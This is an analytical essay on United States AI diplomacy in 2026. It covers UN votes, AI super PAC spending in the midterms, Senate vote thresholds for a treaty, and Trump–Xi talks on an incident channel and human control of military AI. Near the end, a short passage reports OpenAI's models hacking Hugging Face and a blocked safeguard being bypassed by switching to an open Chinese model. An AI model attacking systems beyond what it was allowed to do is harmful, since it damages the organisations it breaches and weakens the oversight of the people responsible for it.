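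The United States began to object openly a month later. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* records the Security Council debate of September 24, at which the United States rejected "centralized control" by international bodies and called concern about social equity, climate and existential risk "ideological fixations". The next day the United States stayed away from the UN's launch of the dialogue, although Microsoft and Meta took part. The United States also told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that efforts to control AI through global bodies were "counterproductive".

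In September, Kratsios rejected efforts to "assert centralized control", which left room for looser kinds of cooperation. By February he rejected global governance altogether, though he presented this as what the administration had always said.

On February 12, 2026, a week before the New Delhi summit, the General Assembly appointed the panel's members. The American representative requested a recorded vote and called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour and 2 against, from the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Newsday reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

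The panel has no power to regulate. It publishes a yearly assessment of existing research, and its co-chairs deliberately left policy recommendations out of the first one. The administration objected to a UN body that might one day support rules, and to China's influence in such bodies. CSIS noticed a change of tactics. The action plan had directed diplomats to counter China inside international organisations, but Kratsios seemed to want those organisations to matter less.

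The United States may also have been motivated by its lead in computing power. According to the panel's figures, which Tanner and colleagues cite, it has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent. A government with that lead has reason to avoid taking questions to an assembly where every country has one vote, because it gives up influence by doing so. Putnam expected such reluctance from self-sufficient countries, which lose little when talks fail.

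The United States also risked little by voting against the panel, because the General Assembly decides by majority and the American vote could not have stopped the appointments. The boycott was only partial. The first full session of the dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser from Kratsios's office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

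### Does Washington accept whatever is voluntary?

Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggested that Washington may support voluntary, non-binding cooperation while opposing formal structures for governing AI worldwide, which would make the speech consistent with the signature. The previous autumn, CSIS had read Kratsios's Security Council speech as sceptical even of voluntary agreements.

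The New Delhi declaration favours the Brookings explanation, since the United States signed a voluntary text that set up no governing body. American votes and speeches at the United Nations also fit, because the panel and the dialogue are formal institutions, even if weak ones. The American decision in Paris fits if the administration objected mainly to the statement's support for those institutions, and fits less well if it objected mainly to the language on inclusion and climate.

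The military summit in A Coruña, Spain, is a problem for this reading. On February 5, 2026, two weeks before New Delhi, the United States and China both declined to sign a declaration there on the use of AI in war. The text was non-binding, according to Pandey (2026) in *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*, and 35 of the 85 countries present signed it. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, noted that of the three such summits, this was the first whose final document neither country supported.

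The administration's reasons are not public. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report, attributed some countries' hesitation to tension between the United States and Europe. Governments also guard their freedom of action more closely in war than in trade, so a defender of Brookings could treat military AI as a separate subject. Even so, making the military declaration voluntary was plainly not enough to secure American support.

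The United States also did not back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review with no legal force, although it had backed the previous edition. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, confirmed this shortly before the New Delhi summit.

The other half of the reading, about formal structures, is too broad. The administration was happy to put an AI fund at the World Bank, which is as formal as any international institution. Pax Silica has members, summits and American funding. In June 2026 its second summit produced a statement on "AI opportunity" that the United States signed with 34 other countries, according to Tanner and colleagues. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published a similar joint statement, whose signatories support "pro-innovation regulation" and an approach that "promotes entrepreneurship and innovation". An agreement among 35 governments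 on how to regulate AI is a modest form of global governance, even if Washington calls it something else.

The subject and sponsor of an agreement seem to predict the American decision better than its legal form does. The administration joined when the text was about adoption and trade, or when the United States led the group. It refused, or voted no, when the subject was restraint, equity or climate, especially when the United Nations was in charge. This explanation was formed after the decisions were known, and half a dozen cases cannot separate the effect of subject from that of sponsor, because the United States does not run most of the forums that discuss restraint. An agreement on severe risks proposed by the United States would be a better test, but it had not proposed one by the summer of 2026.

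## AI money and the 2026 midterm elections

AI executives and investors spent tens of millions of dollars trying to influence the congressional elections of November 3, 2026. Democrats won both chambers, so an AI treaty would now need fewer Republican votes in the Senate. Trump still decides whether to negotiate one, and voters had no direct say in what his administration signed in New Delhi or opposed at the United Nations.

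### The two networks

Most of this money passed through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The network supports light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws.

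Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave the network $25 million each, as Sataua (2026) reported in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million.

Public First, which launched some months after Leading the Future to counter it, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic is an important backer. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an investigation for The Intercept (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First and stipulated that none of it go to elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. The condition may matter less than it appears to, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for its other work and ask other donors to pay for campaigns.

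Leading the Future supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission, while Public First uses Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Both networks follow the model of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to reward allies in both parties and punish opponents. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) similarly described the industry groups' aims as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

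Voters could not always see where the money went. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

### How much they spent

Published spending totals range from about $50 million to $250 million, mostly because they count different things. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the largest, $250 million for crypto and AI super PACs combined, including $170 million by crypto super PACs. The remaining $80 million or so for AI is close to the $79 million that Sataua and Stan took from Molly White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch.

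| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $250 million | Crypto and AI super PACs, primaries and general election |
| $79 million | AI super PACs only, across 68 House and Senate seats |
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First only, primaries only |
| About $10 million | Leading the Future only, general election |

The last two rows come from The Intercept and WIRED. Subtracting their amounts from $79 million leaves roughly $18 million for Public First's general-election spending and for smaller groups. One smaller group, the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, spent just over $1 million on Michigan's Republican Senate candidate. Another, the Guardrails Alliance, describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger regulation. The totals exclude state elections, where super PACs on both sides were also active (Chenoweth 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state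 elections*).

The Intercept and White also appear to disagree about where the money went. Sledge reported in The Intercept that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. White, in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), found that nearly three-quarters of crypto and AI money had gone to competitive races. Her figure includes the $64 million that crypto groups spent on one Ohio Senate race, while AI groups had put most of their money into primaries.

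AI groups accounted for only about 2 percent of outside spending on House and Senate races, which PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* puts at almost $4 billion, based on federal filings. Their money could still matter in a primary, where fewer people vote and candidates of the same party often agree on most issues.

### Alex Bores and New York's 12th District

The networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator and co-author of New York's RAISE Act, was running for Congress in the 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million. In all, outside groups spent over $40 million, making it the most expensive House primary of the cycle. Bores lost to Micah Lasher.

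Bores lost the primary, as Leading the Future wanted, but it is hard to attribute his loss to the group's spending. The network that supported him spent nearly twice as much as the one that opposed him. Attack advertisements might have been more effective than supportive ones, or Lasher might have won anyway.

The industry did not gain an obvious ally, because Lasher, the winner, had also campaigned on AI safety. If the spending was meant to make AI regulation a losing issue in Democratic primaries, his campaign suggests that it failed in this one. Bores argued in an interview with The Intercept that the money had drawn more attention to AI.

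The spending may have been a warning to other legislators. A state senator now knows that sponsoring a frontier AI bill could bring millions of dollars in attack advertisements. Such a warning would mainly deter legislators from introducing bills, so its effect is difficult to measure. In Congress, at least, legislators did not obviously retreat. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act the month after the primary, and senators were discussing a stricter bill by September.

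Leading the Future became more cautious after June. By October 26 it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, although its network still had $34 million in cash. Observers told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular it was and was avoiding contested races. The network may also have wanted to save money, and it finished the cycle with just over $20 million. According to Stan, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

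### The South Carolina Senate race

The AI industry spent more on the South Carolina race than on any other competitive general-election race. American Mission and Building the Future, a super PAC that supports data centres, spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican incumbent. White's count is nearly $4.1 million. Both figures are based on her tracker, so the difference may come from later filings or from which groups each count included.

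Darline Graham had taken over the Senate seat after the death of her brother, Lindsey Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1 percent to 46.7 percent. Trump had carried South Carolina by almost 18 points two years earlier, according to Silverman and Frank in *Annie Andrews Beats Darline Graham, Delivering South Carolina Shock*. The Sumter Item's *Democrat Annie Andrews wins US Senate election in South Carolina* (2026) described the result as the end of decades of Republican dominance.

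The AI money may have hurt Graham by giving Andrews a memorable line of attack, but she might have lost without it. Democrats also won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932, and AI groups had spent only $81,000 there. A swing large enough to win Kansas could have won South Carolina even without the data centre argument. Some of the AI money went to Graham's primary runoff, which she won, so it was not all wasted.

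### Why wins and losses are poor measures of influence

A super PAC can improve its record by backing candidates who are certain to win. White found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, according to WIRED. Spending on a safe incumbent may still buy goodwill or access, but the incumbent's win doesn't show that it did.

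The record in closer races has the opposite problem, because Republicans lost many of them. The table shows the networks' spending in some of these races. The figures for Florida, Montana and Nebraska are Sataua's, and the others are White's.

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
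| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | – | Flint conceded |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican), in her primary | – | Buckhout lost in November |
| Colorado 8th District | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | – | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican), in his primary | Marques lost in November |
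| Nebraska Senate | – | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

A candidate's party predicts these results better than AI policy does. Ricketts was the only Republican in the table to win, and both networks backed Republicans who lost. Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", but candidates it backed lost in Florida and Alabama.

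Groups with no interest in AI had similar results. PaidForPolitics found that SLF PAC, a leading Republican group in Senate races, spent only 3 percent of its $345 million on the winning side, while its Democratic counterpart spent all of its $281.5 million on the winning side. These percentages are probably a poor measure of how persuasive each group was.

Candidates can also change their positions before the election. If two rivals both promise to support federal preemption so that Leading the Future will leave them alone, the network has succeeded without spending anything, whoever wins. Public First likewise gets what it wants if voters' anger leads both candidates to promise tougher rules. White thinks much of the crypto groups' leverage came from legislators' fear of them, and that their losses have reduced it. The same could be true of the AI groups. How the new Congress behaves in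 2027 will be better evidence of the groups' influence than the election results.

Public First supports stronger AI safeguards, but it also backs Ricketts, a security hawk who leads the MATCH Act on chipmaking machines. Its reasons for backing him are not documented. His re-election helps export controls more clearly than it helps any agreement that would restrain both American and Chinese developers.

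The Senate results did not consistently match senators' views on state AI laws either. Susan Collins of Maine, who had cosponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium in 2025, lost her seat although the Alliance for a Better Future spent $810,000 supporting her. Democrats also won the North Carolina seat of Thom Tillis, who had cast the only vote to keep the moratorium.

### What voters decided about data centres

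On election day, communities in ten states also voted on 41 local measures about data centres, and voters sided against the developers in 40 of them. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists 21 of the measures in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Conneaut and three other Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and Granville and several others banned all data centres.

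Voters gave mostly local reasons. They worried about electricity and water, how much land the sites cover, and noise from cooling systems and generators. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, also emphasised energy bills and local control.

Texas Democrats made similar arguments, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). James Talarico, who won a Senate seat, wanted to end a state tax exemption for data centres that one research group expects to cost about $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, who won the race for governor, had called for a moratorium on data centres until the legislature could pass restrictions. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters resented officials who closed schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centres.

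Opposition to data centres is not good evidence of support for an international agreement on AI. Someone who votes against a data centre because of its noise may not mind if the company builds it two counties away. A treaty limiting the training of frontier models might mean fewer data centres, but it would not necessarily lower electricity bills, and it could require concessions to China that the same voter would dislike. Opposition to data centres could even lead companies to build more of them abroad, where American officials would find them harder to inspect.

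Opinion polls also need careful reading, because a question about AI may not measure support for international agreements. In a Bowling Green State University poll in October, 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centre construction, but that result does not show what they think of rules for AI models or agreements with other governments. In the AI Policy Institute's earlier survey, respondents chose between caution and speed in AI policy, but the question was not about any particular agreement. A useful poll on an agreement would have to describe what each country gives up and how each would check on the other.

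AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, as Smith wrote afterwards. Stanton and Bickerton (2026), in *Midterms map shows Senate before and after*, attributed the Republicans' difficulties to Trump's unpopularity and to anger over fuel prices and the cost of living. But technology shares lost about $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the vote, so investors seem to have expected the election to affect the industry.

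The result made hostility to technology companies look politically safer. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, won in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers", even though crypto groups spent more against him than they have ever spent on a race. Senators who want to impose duties on developers have less reason to fear the industry's money than they did a year ago. That could help a domestic AI law pass, which would let a president make firmer promises abroad.

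### The Senate in January 2027

The last Senate race to be decided was in Alaska, where the Democrat Mary Peltola won. Her victory brought Democrats and their independent allies to 56 seats, up from 47, and left Republicans with 44, according to the Associated Press count in *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (Hanson, 2026). NBC News estimated that Democrats would have 259 seats in the House and Republicans 176.

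The table shows how many Republican senators Democrats would need if all 100 senators voted and the Democratic side stayed united.

| Action | Votes needed | Republicans needed before the election | Republicans needed from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a nominee | 51 | 4 | 0 |
| End debate on most bills | 60 | 13 | 4 |
| Consent to a treaty | 67 | 20 | 11 |
| Override a veto | 67 | 20 | 11 |

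A treaty that every Democrat supported would therefore need votes from a quarter of the Senate's Republicans. Absences can lower the threshold. If six Republicans were absent, 63 votes would be enough, and only seven of the remaining Republicans would have to agree.

The number 11 is easy to misuse, though, because only Trump can submit a treaty to the Senate until January 2029. Many Republicans would probably support a treaty because he había submitted it, and the doubtful votes could be Democratic ones. If all 44 Republicans voted for it, he would still need 23 Democrats. Some Democrats might refuse to give him a success, and others might distrust China or want stricter terms. He would need more Democrats if a few Republican hawks voted against it.

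The new majority's clearest powers are those it can use without the president. Stevenson, in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, quotes the political scientist Casey Burgat, who calls confirmations "the number one thing" Democrats control alone. Michael Thorning of the Bipartisan Policy Center thinks the Senate may consider almost none of Trump's nominees. Senior officials at the State and Commerce Departments need confirmation, so Democrats could delay nominees for those posts until the administration explained what it was offering other governments on AI. With 56 seats, the leadership can lose five members and still win such a vote.

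Committee chairs can also hold hearings, demand documents and issue subpoenas. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, predicted that technology executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. Hearings can establish what a company already does and what its staff think of the risks, though they cannot make it test its models. Negotiators would need that information before making promises about American laboratories.

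Control over funding is a more limited power. A majority in either chamber can block money for something the president wants, such as the program to export American AI, but adding money for something he does not want is harder. A bill to expand the government's testing of frontier models, for example, would normally need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. He and the Democrats will have to agree on spending bills to keep the government running, which gives each side something to trade.

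Democrats still cannot negotiate an agreement or make Trump do so. If he vetoed a domestic law with the same content, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override him. Sarah Binder, a political scientist at George Washington University and the Brookings Institution, suggests that getting 67 Senate votes instead of 60 may be less difficult than it looks. She argues that few senators are in the ideological centre, so a bill that Democrats had changed enough to win four Republicans might attract a dozen or more. A dozen would be enough in the Senate to override a veto.

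Her argument fits AI better than it fits many other subjects, because Republicans such as Josh Hawley already want to impose duties on developers. It fits less well if winning Republican votes required federal preemption, because Democrats could then lose some of their own 56 votes. The bills left over from 2026 show how difficult that bargain is.

Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute thinks Republicans are most likely to join Democrats on proposals that return authority from the president to Congress. One such proposal would be a law, modeled on the Iran act, requiring the president to submit AI agreements to Congress for review. It would let Congress examine, and perhaps delay, a deal with China.

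## The 2026 talks between the United States and China

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. They agreed to have their officials hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither country is reported to have promised to test, delay or limit a model.

Trump did not need anyone's approval for these steps, but he took them while legislators, companies and campaigners were arguing about how dangerous AI had become. His own statements about the danger changed considerably between September and November.

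### From Beijing to New York

The talks grew out of Trump's visit to Beijing from May 13 to 15. The White House published its summary of the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), on May 17. On May 19, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in response to a reporter's question that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency.

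Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising". DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of comments by specialists on the two countries' technology relations, was more cautious about the new channels for talks.

While the administration was agreeing to discuss AI safety with China that spring, it was also taking action against the country. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists sanctions on Chinese firms whose satellite images had helped Iran strike American forces, and a White House memo in which Michael Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI.

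Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent handled preparations for Xi's visit to Washington in September. A few days before the summit, he met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry then announced that the countries had held their first dialogue on AI. Biden's officials had held one round of talks in Geneva in 2024, so this was the first only under Trump.

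### Pressure at home before the summit

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) described a surge of public attention to AI risk after the resignation. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade, although he considered current models low-risk.

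The companies said they were slowing down in response. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown, while warning that Chinese companies might pull ahead. Sam Altman also held back development at OpenAI, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." In 2025 OpenAI had cited competition with China in arguing against state laws.

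The warnings quickly reached Congress. On September 18, 29 House Democrats led by Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs wrote to Bessent and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio. According to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026), they cited the previous week's warnings from researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI. They wanted the administration to pursue four aims with China:

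- shared safety standards and "red lines"
- a permanent channel for emergencies and unusual events
- action on the spread of advanced AI to third parties
- contact between American and Chinese safety researchers

Maria Cantwell and 16 other senators wrote to Trump on September 23, the day before the summit. According to *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, a release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, they requested a "formal agreement" on the development, testing and use of frontier models. The senators wanted the talks to cover human control of autonomous systems and "technological verification of any agreed upon terms". They did not specify whether the agreement should be a treaty. They also supported the more limited dialogue that the administration was already planning.

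John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Trump on the same day as the House Democrats and gave the opposite advice. He warned against concessions and called for more effort to keep American AI and chipmaking technology out of China, as The Straits Times' *Republican China committee chair urges tough Trump line with Xi* (2026) reported. He also wanted Trump to threaten severe consequences over reports that Chinese entities had helped Iran choose targets. Trump had already played down one such report, saying that China and the United States spied on each other.

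Some legislators wanted to go much further than a dialogue. In September Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw AI that surpasses humans and systems that show listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason objected, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), that the bill's definitions would cover existing systems. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

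Casar also signed the House Democrats' letter, which suggests that he saw diplomacy and a domestic ban as compatible. The two may even depend on each other, because a ban only in the United States would be the one-sided restraint that security hawks fear. Supporters of a ban therefore have good reason to want China included.

Parts of the populist right shared the fear of advanced AI. In October 2025, Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. But people who fear AI may still oppose a deal with Beijing. Bannon has been among the most hostile critics of the Chinese Communist Party for years, and the statement he signed does not mention China.

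The dialogue was acceptable to most of these groups because it required so little of them. Safety advocates could see it as a start, and hawks lost nothing as long as Trump did not trade chips for it. The groups would have disagreed sharply over the formal agreement that Cantwell wanted.

### What the two governments announced in September

On the morning of September 24, before he met Xi, Trump posted that "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI, would be a big topic. "I want to leave it exactly where it is," he wrote. "That is China's position also." He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department.

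Xi took a different position in public a few hours later. He said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) noted that the leaders had never before jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Roytburg pointed out that Xi's phrase closely matched what speakers had told the UN Security Council the day before, and that it let Beijing present itself as the responsible party.

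The White House released the results late on September 25 in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to the passage on AI, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and would hold the next exchange by November. They had also agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents.

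Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives nearly the same account. AI was the seventh of the eight items, between drug enforcement and the lease of two giant pandas to the Atlanta zoo. The Chinese list also mentions a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported this plan alongside the AI channel.

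The two accounts differ mainly over a name. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's statement that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Xinhua does not mention this and calls the new body the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference has no practical effect, but it shows that a White House statement alone does not establish what China accepted.

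Neither government explained how the incident channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. A model breaking into a foreign company's computers might count, as might the theft of model weights or a laboratory accident that harmed nobody outside the laboratory. Each government could decide for itself, after an incident, whether it qualified.

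### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

Trump had dismissed the warnings before the summit. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). On September 22 he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, although Bessent had just proposed a formal channel to China.

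Trump's administration changed its domestic AI policy within days of the summit. On September 29 he and a group of technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The same day, he ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", without changing its legal definition, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. On October 4 he announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton.

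The Accord was given deadlines on December 3. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The auditors can therefore start work a month before the standards are due, and the companies that hire them will largely determine how much they check at first.

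Biden had also relied on voluntary promises from developers, but his officials obtained them before proposing similar terms to other countries. Trump's officials reversed the order, agreeing to talks with China four days before the Accord. American negotiators can describe the Accord to their Chinese counterparts, but it gives them no way to enforce its terms if a company withdraws.

The Accord could also help or hinder the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would make outside audits compulsory. A company that already pays an auditor has less to lose from a law that requires one. But it can argue that the Accord has made the law unnecessary, and some companies would probably prefer that outcome.

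In early November, Trump said, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19, in Shenzhen, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

These statements are less contradictory if Trump uses "guardrails" to mean voluntary promises and understandings between governments, and "regulation" to mean laws. On that reading, he changed his mind a lot about whether the danger was real, but much less about what to do. His remedies did change somewhat. In September his only guardrail was the Justice Department, which mostly acts after someone has broken the law, whereas the Accord's safety teams and auditors are supposed to find problems earlier.

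He may also have been adjusting his words to his audience, and he has reversed himself on AI policy before, as with the export of Nvidia's H20 chip. The Accord and its deadlines are better evidence of a change than his remarks because they required officials and companies to act.

### Shenzhen and the unwritten military understanding

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted their approaches and reported Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Xinhua did not say that Trump had agreed.

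Trump said afterwards that the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

The next day Bessent announced something more specific on the television channel CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as calling it one of the trip's major achievements. He described the agreement in three ways, which do not mean the same thing:

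- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

If a commander launched a swarm of drones that then chose their own targets, this would break the first version, because the drones would be making military decisions with no human involved. It would satisfy the third, because a human ordered the operation. It might satisfy the second, depending on what counts as a major action.

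That day, the White House published a fact sheet on the trip, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026). But Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), found no mention of the military understanding in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

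| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue, September | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
| Guardrails, November | Trump said that some "joint guardrails" were needed | Xi called for more communication and coordination on safety risks |
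| Human control, November | Bessent reported an agreement on military decisions | Xi spoke of human control over AI in general, not of military uses |

Biden and Xi's 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons was also spoken, but both governments recorded it. The Shenzhen understanding covers more kinds of military action and is less well documented. Xi may have agreed to it and preferred not to publicise it, or Bessent may have described a general remark about human control as a more specific commitment. In Spain in February 2026, both countries had declined to sign a non-binding text on military AI, so each has been reluctant to put such commitments in writing.

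The United States would have little trouble keeping the understanding in its weakest form, because a Pentagon directive of 2012, revised in 2023, already required commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The strongest form could cause problems for defences that must fire at incoming missiles faster than a person can react.

The September announcements had promised another exchange by November. The Korea Times wrote that this probably referred to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the dialogue's second round was part of a conversation between the two presidents. Xinhua's account of that conversation does not mention the dialogue or whether the incident channel was working.

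### Why the administration agreed to talk

By China's account, Trump and Xi agreed to the AI dialogue in May, about four months before Coxon resigned and Democrats wrote their letters, so the September alarm cannot have prompted it. Ordinary summit diplomacy is a better explanation. The leaders had planned a series of meetings, and each needed results that both governments could announce. In September these included tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Trump also wanted Xi to produce more refined fuel, since energy prices were hurting Republicans before the midterm elections. A dialogue on AI required neither side to give anything up and made the relationship look useful.

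House Democrats asked for an incident channel on September 18, only days before Bessent proposed one to He Lifeng. It is more likely that both were reacting to the same events than that Bessent acted on the Democrats' request. Officials seldom prepare a proposal to a rival power over a weekend, and Republican cabinet members have little reason to follow the advice of House Democrats.

That summer, OpenAI's models had hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that when his team tried to use closed American models to defend the company, the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team turned to an open Chinese model. The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had already persuaded one House Democrat to seek a compromise on federal AI law. Cantwell and her colleagues also wrote that "safety incidents" had shown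 a threat to national and international infrastructure.

Bessent limited his proposal to incidents that affected national security, which fits a concern about cyberattacks better than one about extinction. The evidence is circumstantial, because Berkowitz does not name an incident that prompted the channel and the administration had other reasons to want contact with Beijing in a crisis.

China's requests probably mattered less than they might appear to. According to Roytburg, looser chip controls were among Xi's main aims in September, but none of the eight items on China's list concerns chips. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips. If Xi hoped to trade AI talks for better chips, he had not succeeded by early December.

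In July China had launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and presented it to developing countries as a way to share AI. Appearing beside Trump as the leader who wanted human control helped Xi promote the organization, whether or not the dialogue achieved anything.

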